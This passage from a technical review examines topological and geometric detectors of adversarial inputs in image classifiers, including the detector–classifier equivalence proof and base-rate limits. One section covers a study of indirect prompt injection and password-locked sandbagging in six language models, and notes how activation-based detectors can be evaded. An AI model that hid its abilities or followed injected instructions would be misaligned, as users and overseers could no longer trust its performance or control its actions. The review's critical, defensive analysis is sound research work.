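| Model | Gain, pixel changes up to 1/255 | Gain, pixel changes up to 4/255 |
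|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| BLIP ViT-B/14 | 1.5% | 0% |
| BLIP ViT-B/129 | 16.7% | 0% |

The gain was zero in two cases because both tests already detected every adversarial batch. In the others, topology may not account for the whole gain, because the new test also differs from SAMMD in comparing the model's internal representations rather than the images themselves. The approach had only a slight advantage on CIFAR-10, and the version based on the second measure was only comparable to existing tests on ImageNet. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where most of the team works, therefore overstated the results when it said that the approach "consistently and significantly outperformed existing defenses".

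The team calculated features for individual images, and the distributions of these features differed between 500 natural and adversarial CIFAR-10 images. But the published detection rates are all for batches. A batch test can detect an ongoing attack but doesn't identify which images are adversarial.

### Six language models

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo et al., 2025) studied six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The main attack was indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model reads while working on a user's task. "Adversarial" has a broader meaning here than in image classification, because the hidden instructions are ordinary text rather than a tiny perturbation.

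Each point in their clouds is the vector of one layer's activations at the last token (word fragment) of one prompt. They drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 of 4,096 poisoned ones, and used 41 numbers to summarise the births, deaths and lifetimes of the topological features in each subsample. A simple classifier using these numbers separated clean from poisoned subsamples perfectly in every model and layer tested.

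In poisoned subsamples, the points were typically further apart and formed fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression", meaning that the structure becomes simpler even though the points spread out. The table shows how many more loops, on average, clean subsamples had than poisoned ones.

| Layer | LLaMA3 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi3-mini 3.8B |
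|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 80 | 119 | 59 |
| 16 | 18 | 155 | 49 |
| 24 | 80 | 154 | 117 |
| 32 | 192 | 166 | −136 |

The pattern reversed in the last layer of Phi3-mini, and in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA3 the number of loops showed no consistent trend. The distance between points, however, increased in all six models.

The pattern was less consistent for their other attack, sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. Fay and colleagues trained two models to answer certain questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. In LLaMA3 8B, loops formed later without the password in all five layers examined, much as they did under prompt injection. In Mistral 7B, this was true in layers 1 and 8 but reversed in layers 16, 24 and 32. The classifier still separated the two states perfectly, but they did not always differ in the way that "compression" implies.

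### Single prompts and simpler measures

Perfect accuracy on subsamples of 4,096 prompts is weak evidence that single prompts can be classified. If the mean of an activation differed between clean and poisoned prompts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the AUC on single prompts would be about 0.53, barely better than guessing. Averaging over 4,096 prompts makes the standard deviation 64 times smaller, so the AUC for subsamples would be practically 1. Subsamples of 100 prompts were enough for perfect classification in the later layers of Mistral 7B, but each subsample was entirely clean or entirely poisoned, whereas a real system would usually receive a few attacks among many ordinary requests.

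The subsamples also overlap. The 128 subsamples contain more than 520,000 prompts in total, counting repeats, while the dataset has a little over 62,000. The subsamples used to train and test the classifier must therefore share many prompts, which makes perfect accuracy easier to reach.

Linear classifiers did almost as well on the harder task of classifying single prompts. Using raw activations from Mistral 7B, linear discriminant analysis was 99.5% accurate in layer 1 and 100% accurate in the other four layers tested. Fay and colleagues write that the topological summaries generally outperform the linear methods, but they compare accuracy at classifying groups of thousands of prompts with accuracy at classifying single prompts. They say they mainly aim to explain how the activations differ, not to detect attacks.

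The explanation also depends largely on a simple quantity. In Mistral 7B, the most informative number was the average death of the connected pieces, which is the average length of a link in the minimum spanning tree, and loop statistics were strongly correlated with it. Fay and colleagues found a similar spread in deeper layers using an ordinary measure, the average angle between activation vectors after subtracting a baseline for each prompt.

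In one experiment, the researchers analysed prompts individually. They plotted each neuron as a point whose coordinates were its activations in two neighbouring layers, then measured the loops in the resulting cloud. Average loop lifetimes differed between 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how each neuron's activation changes between layers, not just on the overall range of activations. But shuffling would also destroy the ordinary correlation between the layers, so this control doesn't show that loops are needed to detect the difference. The results are averages and don't include detection rates.

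The content of the prompts is harder to rule out as an explanation. Poisoned prompts contain an extra request, often a harmful one from a safety benchmark, and in the sandbagging experiment the prompt contains a password in only one of the two states. The activations might differ simply because the texts do. Prompts with harmless extra requests or meaningless passwords would be better controls.

There is some evidence that the model's response matters too. In the middle layers, activations varied in more directions than for clean prompts when the model carried out or ignored an injected request, and in fewer when it refused. But the refused requests may also have been more obviously harmful, so their content may explain part of the difference.

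Fay and colleagues also tested attacks from a public competition, some of them designed to evade another activation-based detector. The activations of the attack prompts formed 4 loops, and those of the clean prompts formed 12. However, the attack cloud had 50 connected pieces and the clean cloud 64, which suggests that the attack cloud contained fewer points, and fewer points usually form fewer loops. In addition, a language model wrote the clean prompts, so the two groups may have differed in style.

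### The cost on large networks

Gebhart and Schrater named computing time as the main drawback of their method. The larger fully connected layer of their MNIST network has about 25.7 million edges, so even the top 1% is about 257,000 edges. Goibert and colleagues reduced computing time by keeping few edges, and found that a small share was enough for good detection on CIFAR-10.

An activation graph has roughly one edge for every multiplication in the network. For VGG16 and a single ImageNet image, that is about 15 billion edges, and the strongest 1% would be 150 million. Finding the connected pieces is possible because it takes little more than sorting the edges by strength, but it is far slower than classifying the image. None of these activation-graph detectors has been shown to work on ImageNet.

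Using point clouds avoids the enormous graph but requires many inputs. Vu and colleagues analysed each batch of 100 ImageNet images together with 3,000 reference images, because analysing every image separately would have taken too long. Fay and colleagues needed about 37 seconds on an A100 data-centre graphics processor for each subsample of 4,096 prompts. Most of that computation goes into finding loops. If most of the signal is in the connected pieces, a minimum spanning tree would provide it in a small fraction of the time.

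## Whether the measures separate the two kinds of input in large image classifiers

On ImageNet, the best detectors catch nearly all adversarial images from familiar attacks, so natural and adversarial inputs differ measurably there. It is less clear that the difference is specific to attacks, because few researchers have checked whether misclassified natural images show it too.

### What a convincing test needs

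Researchers should report the full distribution of a measure for both kinds of input, or at least detection rates at several low false positive rates. The averages can differ even when most values overlap, and a measure with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the low false positive rates that matter. Suppose a measure follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of input, with an AUC of 0.976. A detector based on it would catch about 68% of adversarial inputs at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 18% at a rate of 0.01%.

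The images should also come from many classes, since some classes are much closer to their neighbours than others. An experiment on ImageNet may still cover only a few classes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), for instance, used a subset with ten of the 1,000 classes. The networks should include vision transformers and adversarially trained models, because a difference found in older networks may not hold for them. The attacks and perturbation sizes should vary too, because both affect how far past the boundary an image ends up, and some of the attacks should be ones not used to build the test.

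The last requirement is a control group of natural images that the network misclassifies. Without one, a measure that detects errors in general would appear to detect adversarial inputs specifically.

The main ImageNet results for the geometric measures meet these requirements only in part.

| Measure | Published result | Networks | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence (Bell and colleagues) | averages, one source class | AlexNet, VGG16 | six attacks |
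| Log-odds under noise (Roth and colleagues) | detection and false positive rates | five convolutional networks | PGD, one size |
| Boundary curvature (Fawzi and colleagues) | accuracy at the best threshold | GoogLeNet | DeepFool, three sizes |
| Loss barriers (Vrabel and colleagues) | means and medians, all classes | GoogLeNet | one set of adversarial images |

Bell and colleagues therefore draw their general conclusion about large ImageNet networks from averages for goldfinch images. The log-odds test has the strongest results of the four, but it was tested against only one attack at one size, which is too little to tell how well it would do on others.

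### Natural errors as a control

A misclassified natural image, like an adversarial image, is on the wrong side of a decision boundary. If it is also close to the boundary, it could have low persistence and take few steps to change label. *Facial Attributes* (2018) formalised this possibility by defining a "natural adversarial" image as a misclassified image that an imperceptible change would correct. It used ordinary attack algorithms to search for such images among photographs of faces. Any such image must lie near a boundary, although nobody has tampered with it.

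Some tests respond to both adversarial and natural errors. *AdvCheck* (2023) examined local gradients, which reflect how strongly a network responds to small changes in its input. It included 500 misclassified training images and 500 misclassified images with simulated weather. Their gradients resembled those of adversarial images, and the detector flagged them too. The detector can therefore catch natural errors, but an unusual gradient does not show that an image is adversarial. The weather images are a weaker control than the training images because they were generated with DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which networks fail.

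An ImageNet experiment found a clearer difference between attacks and ordinary errors. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared a network's class probabilities for an image with those for its mirror image. Their score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ),

where pₖ is the probability of class k for the original and qₖ its probability for the mirror image. The score is zero if mirroring changes nothing. They calculated it for 5,000 ImageNet test images on Inception-ResNet-V2, using the Carlini-Wagner attack with a target class to make the adversarial versions. Adversarial images had much higher scores than correctly classified ones, and their scores were also fairly well separated from those of natural errors. The natural errors were harder to tell from correct classifications.

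Adversarial images were less stable than ordinary errors, at least under mirroring, but part of the gap may come from the choice of target class. Bahat and colleagues assigned the target classes at random, so many of their adversarial labels had nothing to do with the picture. Suppose an attack makes the network 90% confident that a dog is a toaster, and mirroring cuts this to 0.1%. If the network divides its confidence between only two classes, the score is about 5.9. If it instead confuses two breeds of dog, mirroring might cut its confidence in the wrong breed from 90% to 30%, for a score of only about 0.8. A fairer control would match adversarial images and ordinary errors on confidence and on how similar the wrong class is to the right one.

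The log-odds results provide an indirect version of the same control. The five ImageNet networks misclassified between 23% and 31% of natural test images, but the test flagged only 0.3% to 1.9% of natural images. If these false positive rates cover the whole test set, as the accuracy figures published with them suggest, the test flagged at most about 1% of the misclassified natural images on VGG16 and 8% on Inception V3. These upper limits assume that every natural image it flagged was misclassified.

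This is some of the best evidence that the log-odds shift is specific to attacks. It also fits Roth and colleagues' explanation that the shift occurs because noise disrupts a perturbation tuned to one particular image, since an ordinary error contains no such perturbation. A direct comparison would be better, though, because the calculation depends on which images they counted.

There is no comparable evidence for persistence, curvature or loss barriers. ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that image models tend to get wrong, would be a demanding source of control images. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that methods for detecting misclassifications did severely worse on it than on ordinary images. If a geometric test flagged adversarial images but not these photographs, it would be responding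 to something other than misclassification.

The opposite control is a heavily perturbed image that the network still classifies correctly. Borji made such images by pushing the pixels far from their original values while keeping the network's loss low. On CIFAR-10, many looked like coloured noise, yet the network still labelled them correctly with nearly full confidence. Detectors based on confidence flagged none of these images at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, while a detector based on the distance between network features flagged all of them. The feature-distance detector responds to unusual inputs even when the network makes no mistake, so its success on ordinary adversarial images wouldn't show that it had detected anything about wrong class regions.

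### Seen and unseen attacks

In recent comparisons, detector performance drops most when the attack changes. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors on a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet, with perturbation limits of 0.05 per pixel value for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD. The attack used for testing was available when building the detector in the "seen" tests but not in the "unseen" tests. The table gives AUC.

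| Detector | FGSM, unseen | PGD, unseen | FGSM, seen | PGD, seen | Carlini-Wagner, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.903 | 0.526 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.588 |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | 0.969 | 0.896 | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.861 |
| Noise and step counts (Yu and colleagues) | 0.726 | 0.860 | 0.726 | 0.860 | 0.808 |
| BEYOND | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.955 |
| RLT (Yun and colleagues) | 0.976 | 0.9999 | 0.976 | 0.9999 | 0.912 |

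The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality separates PGD images almost perfectly after training on them, but is close to chance without that training. It does poorly on Carlini-Wagner images even after training on them. If leaving the data manifold raised an input's dimension in a consistent way, the detector should transfer much better. The latent neighbourhood graph, which links an input to similar stored examples, also loses accuracy on PGD images when it has not been trained on them, but far less.

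The last two detectors need no adversarial images for training. BEYOND uses a separate large network to check whether an image's features agree with those of altered copies. RLT combines two scores. The first uses small auxiliary networks, trained on natural images, to reconstruct an image's earlier activations from its last hidden layer, and is high if the reconstruction fails badly at a few layers. The second compares changes in the prediction with changes in the features when the image is mildly transformed.

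Yun and colleagues base RLT on the idea that an adversarial perturbation grows abruptly at a few layers. For an original and an altered image, let dₖ be the mean squared difference between their activations at layer k, with d₀ the difference between the images themselves. The amplification at each step is

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ.

Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, amplification exceeded its usual range at some layer in 87.5% of adversarial pairs, but in 3.6% of pairs made by cropping, mirroring or adding random noise. On average, one layer accounted for 70% of an adversarial pair's total amplification.

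Much of this difference may come from the choice of comparison. The product of all the amplifications is the final difference divided by the initial one, because the intermediate terms cancel. It will therefore be large for an attack, which turns a tiny change into a new label, and small for cropping or mirroring, which change pixel values greatly but usually keep the label. Random noise of the same length as each adversarial perturbation would be a better comparison. The concentration in a few layers is more interesting, because the total amplification doesn't determine where it occurs.

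RLT also worked on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With perturbations of up to 0.03, the AUC for PGD was 0.907 on CIFAR-10 and 0.845 on CIFAR-100, well below the ImageNet value for DenseNet-121.

Two other studies address parts of the gap for newer models. *Protego* (2025) compares detectors for vision transformers on the ImageNet validation set and reports AUC. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses three CLIP-style models, training its detector on PGD images and testing it on four other attacks without retraining. This design suits testing transfer between attacks, but the largest dataset is Tiny-ImageNet, which has much smaller images and fewer classes than ImageNet.

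### Distance to the boundary in a vision transformer

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues test geometry more directly in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026). They start from the fact that an adversarial image within distance ε of its source must also lie within ε of a decision boundary, because the line back to the source crosses one.

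They turn this into a condition on the scores. Let q be the lead of the top class over the runner-up, and suppose the natural image x has label i and the adversarial image x′ has label j. The difference zⱼ − zᵢ is at most −q(x) at x and at least q(x′) at x′, so it rises by at least q(x) + q(x′). If L is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its list of scores can change per unit of distance, the difference between two scores can rise by at most √2·Lε. Therefore

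q(x′) ≤ √2·Lε − q(x) ≤ √2·Lε.

An input whose lead exceeds this limit can't be an adversarial image made with a perturbation of size ε or less. For ordinary pretrained networks, known values of L are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from how the scores change near the input under test. With this estimate, the guarantee no longer holds for some inputs. In experiments, they can check which detections are still guaranteed, but only by using the original image, which a deployed detector would not have.

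They tested two versions of the detector on 500 ImageNet images. The table shows ViT-B/16 results for the version with the higher detection rates and for a later form of the step-counting detector by Zhao and colleagues. The adversarial images were generated with an l2 version of BIM.

| l2 limit | Detected, Zhang and colleagues | Natural images flagged | Detected, step counts | Natural images flagged |
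|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 89.5% | 11.2% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% | 11.2% |

The step counts show that adversarial images are generally easier than natural ones to push over a decision boundary on a current type of network, across a tenfold range of perturbation sizes. Even at the largest limit, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by only about two-thirds of a grey level. At the smallest limit, the change is about a fifteenth of a level, and rounding the image to 8-bit values would erase most of it.

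The first detector's false positives rise with the limit because more natural images then lie within that distance of a decision boundary. On ResNet-50, they rose from 9.4% at 0.1 to 53.5% at 1.0. In the same study, ordinary BIM attacks fooled the ImageNet classifier on 4.7% of images at the smallest limit and 45.8% at the largest. These figures suggest that the detector mostly flags natural images that an attacker could easily fool. Misclassified natural images should trigger it too when the top class only narrowly leads the runner-up, though Zhang and colleagues don't break down the false positives this way.

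Distance to the boundary separates adversarial from natural images only while the attack is small compared with a natural image's typical distance to the boundary. This is why distance can work as a signal here, even though adversarial CIFAR-10 images in an earlier experiment were slightly further from the boundary than natural ones. On a CIFAR-10 VGG16, an attack size limit of 0.5 was enough to bring the false positive rate to 93.6%.

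Adversarial training lowered that rate to 32.2%, and the test still detected 99.6% of PGD images. In CLIP, however, adversarial training largely removed the difference in feature drift. These results are compatible because adversarial training moves natural images away from the boundary, which helps a test based on distance, but can also make the network respond more evenly to noise, which hurts a test based on drift. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues report ImageNet detection rates for an adversarially trained classifier, so the CLIP results remain the closest evidence for large adversarially trained models.

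### A detector based on two sets of neighbours

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. One is the space of network features, where an attack moves the image towards a wrong class. The other is a version of pixel space in which each value is rounded to a nearby prime, up or down depending on a secret key. The researchers measure the mismatch between the two sets of neighbours with six scores and train a classifier on those scores. Four are Gromov-Wasserstein distances, which compare the distances within one set of points with those within another. The other two measure how much the mix of class labels differs between the sets.

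The prime numbers may matter less than the theory suggests. The rounding should absorb small perturbations, but with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 10,000, Kaul and colleagues calculate that it can absorb a change of at most 0.0018 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than half a grey level. There are 1,229 primes below 10,000, nearly five times the number of grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the rounding changes each pixel by less than one grey level. The second space is therefore almost the same as ordinary pixel space.

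A mismatch between an image's pixel neighbours and its feature neighbours is still a plausible sign of attack, because an attack moves the image much further in feature space than in pixel space. But a natural image that the network misclassifies can also have features close to those of the wrong class, so such images would be an especially useful control for this detector.

### When attacks are rare

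Suppose a test detects 99% of adversarial inputs at a false positive rate of 1%, and one input in 10,000 is adversarial. Out of a million inputs, 100 are adversarial, and the test detects 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 natural inputs. Only 99 of the 10,098 flags, about one in 100, are correct.

For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. The log-odds test's best rate on ImageNet is 0.3%, with VGG16, and at that rate about one flag in 31 would be correct. The step-counting detector has a rate of 11.2% on ViT-B/16, so fewer than one in 1,000 of its flags would be correct. Such a test could still be useful during a suspected attack, when adversarial inputs are more common, or if each flag triggers only a quick second check.

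Misclassified natural images make the problem worse. An ImageNet classifier with 77% accuracy misclassifies 230,000 of every million natural images. If a test flagged just 1% of those and no other natural images, it would produce 2,300 false positives for every 100 adversarial images.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. If a test flags none of 500 natural images, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. Yun and colleagues sort the scores of n natural images in increasing order and use the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as their threshold, where α is the desired false positive rate. A target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 images, and with exactly 9,999 the threshold is the highest score among them.

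The guarantee on how often the detector flags natural images applies only if future images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. With a threshold set on 5,000 natural images for a target of 5%, the detector flagged 5.6% of another 5,000. When the natural images changed substantially, the old threshold could flag too many. Resetting it on images of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in all five cases tested.

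### Robust detectors and robust classifiers

All these rates are for attackers who don't account for the test. Attackers who know which test is in use and plan for it have defeated many such tests. Roth and colleagues report that, against such attackers, their own test detected between 71% and 81% of adversarial images on three CIFAR-10 networks, with false positive rates of 2.8% to 4.5%.

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier, which is a theoretical reason to doubt claims that a detector works against every attack. Here a detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust for a natural input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either rejects that input or gives it the same label.

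The new classifier works as follows on an input x′, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 from x:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust for x at distance ε, and let x′ be any input within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x′, the label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search must find an accepted input, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any input x″ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepted x″, it must have given it the correct label. The new classifier is therefore correct for every input within ε/2 of x.

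The halved distance resembles a property of error-correcting codes, which can correct about half as many errors as they can detect. The search may have to examine an enormous number of points, which makes the classifier impractically slow for a deep network, but the classifier needs no additional training data.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects an input whenever some point within ε/2 of it has a different label. Suppose this detector accepted an adversarial input x′ that is at distance ε from x and has the wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of x′ would then have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x′. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier could not have been robust at x. The drawback is that the detector also rejects any natural input that is too close to a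 boundary, much as the detector of Zhang and colleagues does.

These results make it possible to compare detectors with classifiers. For a claim at distance ε, the share of natural inputs for which a detector is robust is at least

1 − false positive rate − missed attacks − ordinary error rate,

provided that the share of missed attacks covers every possible attack within ε. The reduction then implies a classifier with at least this accuracy at ε/2. Tramèr applied the calculation to 14 published detectors and compared the results with the best robust classifiers of the time. Three of them appear below.

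| Detector and dataset | Claimed distance ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, MNIST | l2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feature Squeezing, ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Log-odds, CIFAR-10 | l∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The log-odds test was one of the two exceptions, but only because the calculation used its results against informed attackers. If its ordinary ImageNet rates for ResNet-101 held against every attack, they would imply a classifier with 76% accuracy at an l∞ distance of 1/255, when the best available reached 55%.

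A strong detection claim could still be true if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr considers this unlikely because robustness seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power. Results from methods with mathematical guarantees also fit the predicted factor of two. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier reached 39% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and one such detector reached 37% at 8/255.

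The proof is compatible with experiments that find a difference for known attacks. It needs the detector to handle every input within ε of x, whereas an experiment with PGD tests only the inputs that PGD produces. If the detector accepts even one wrongly labelled input elsewhere in that region, the search in step 2 may find it, and the new classifier may fail. Detecting 99% of PGD images therefore doesn't imply any advance in robust classification. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the log-odds test's 95.0% detection rate for ordinary PGD images is still correct for those images, even though the test detected 75.5% of images from informed attackers.
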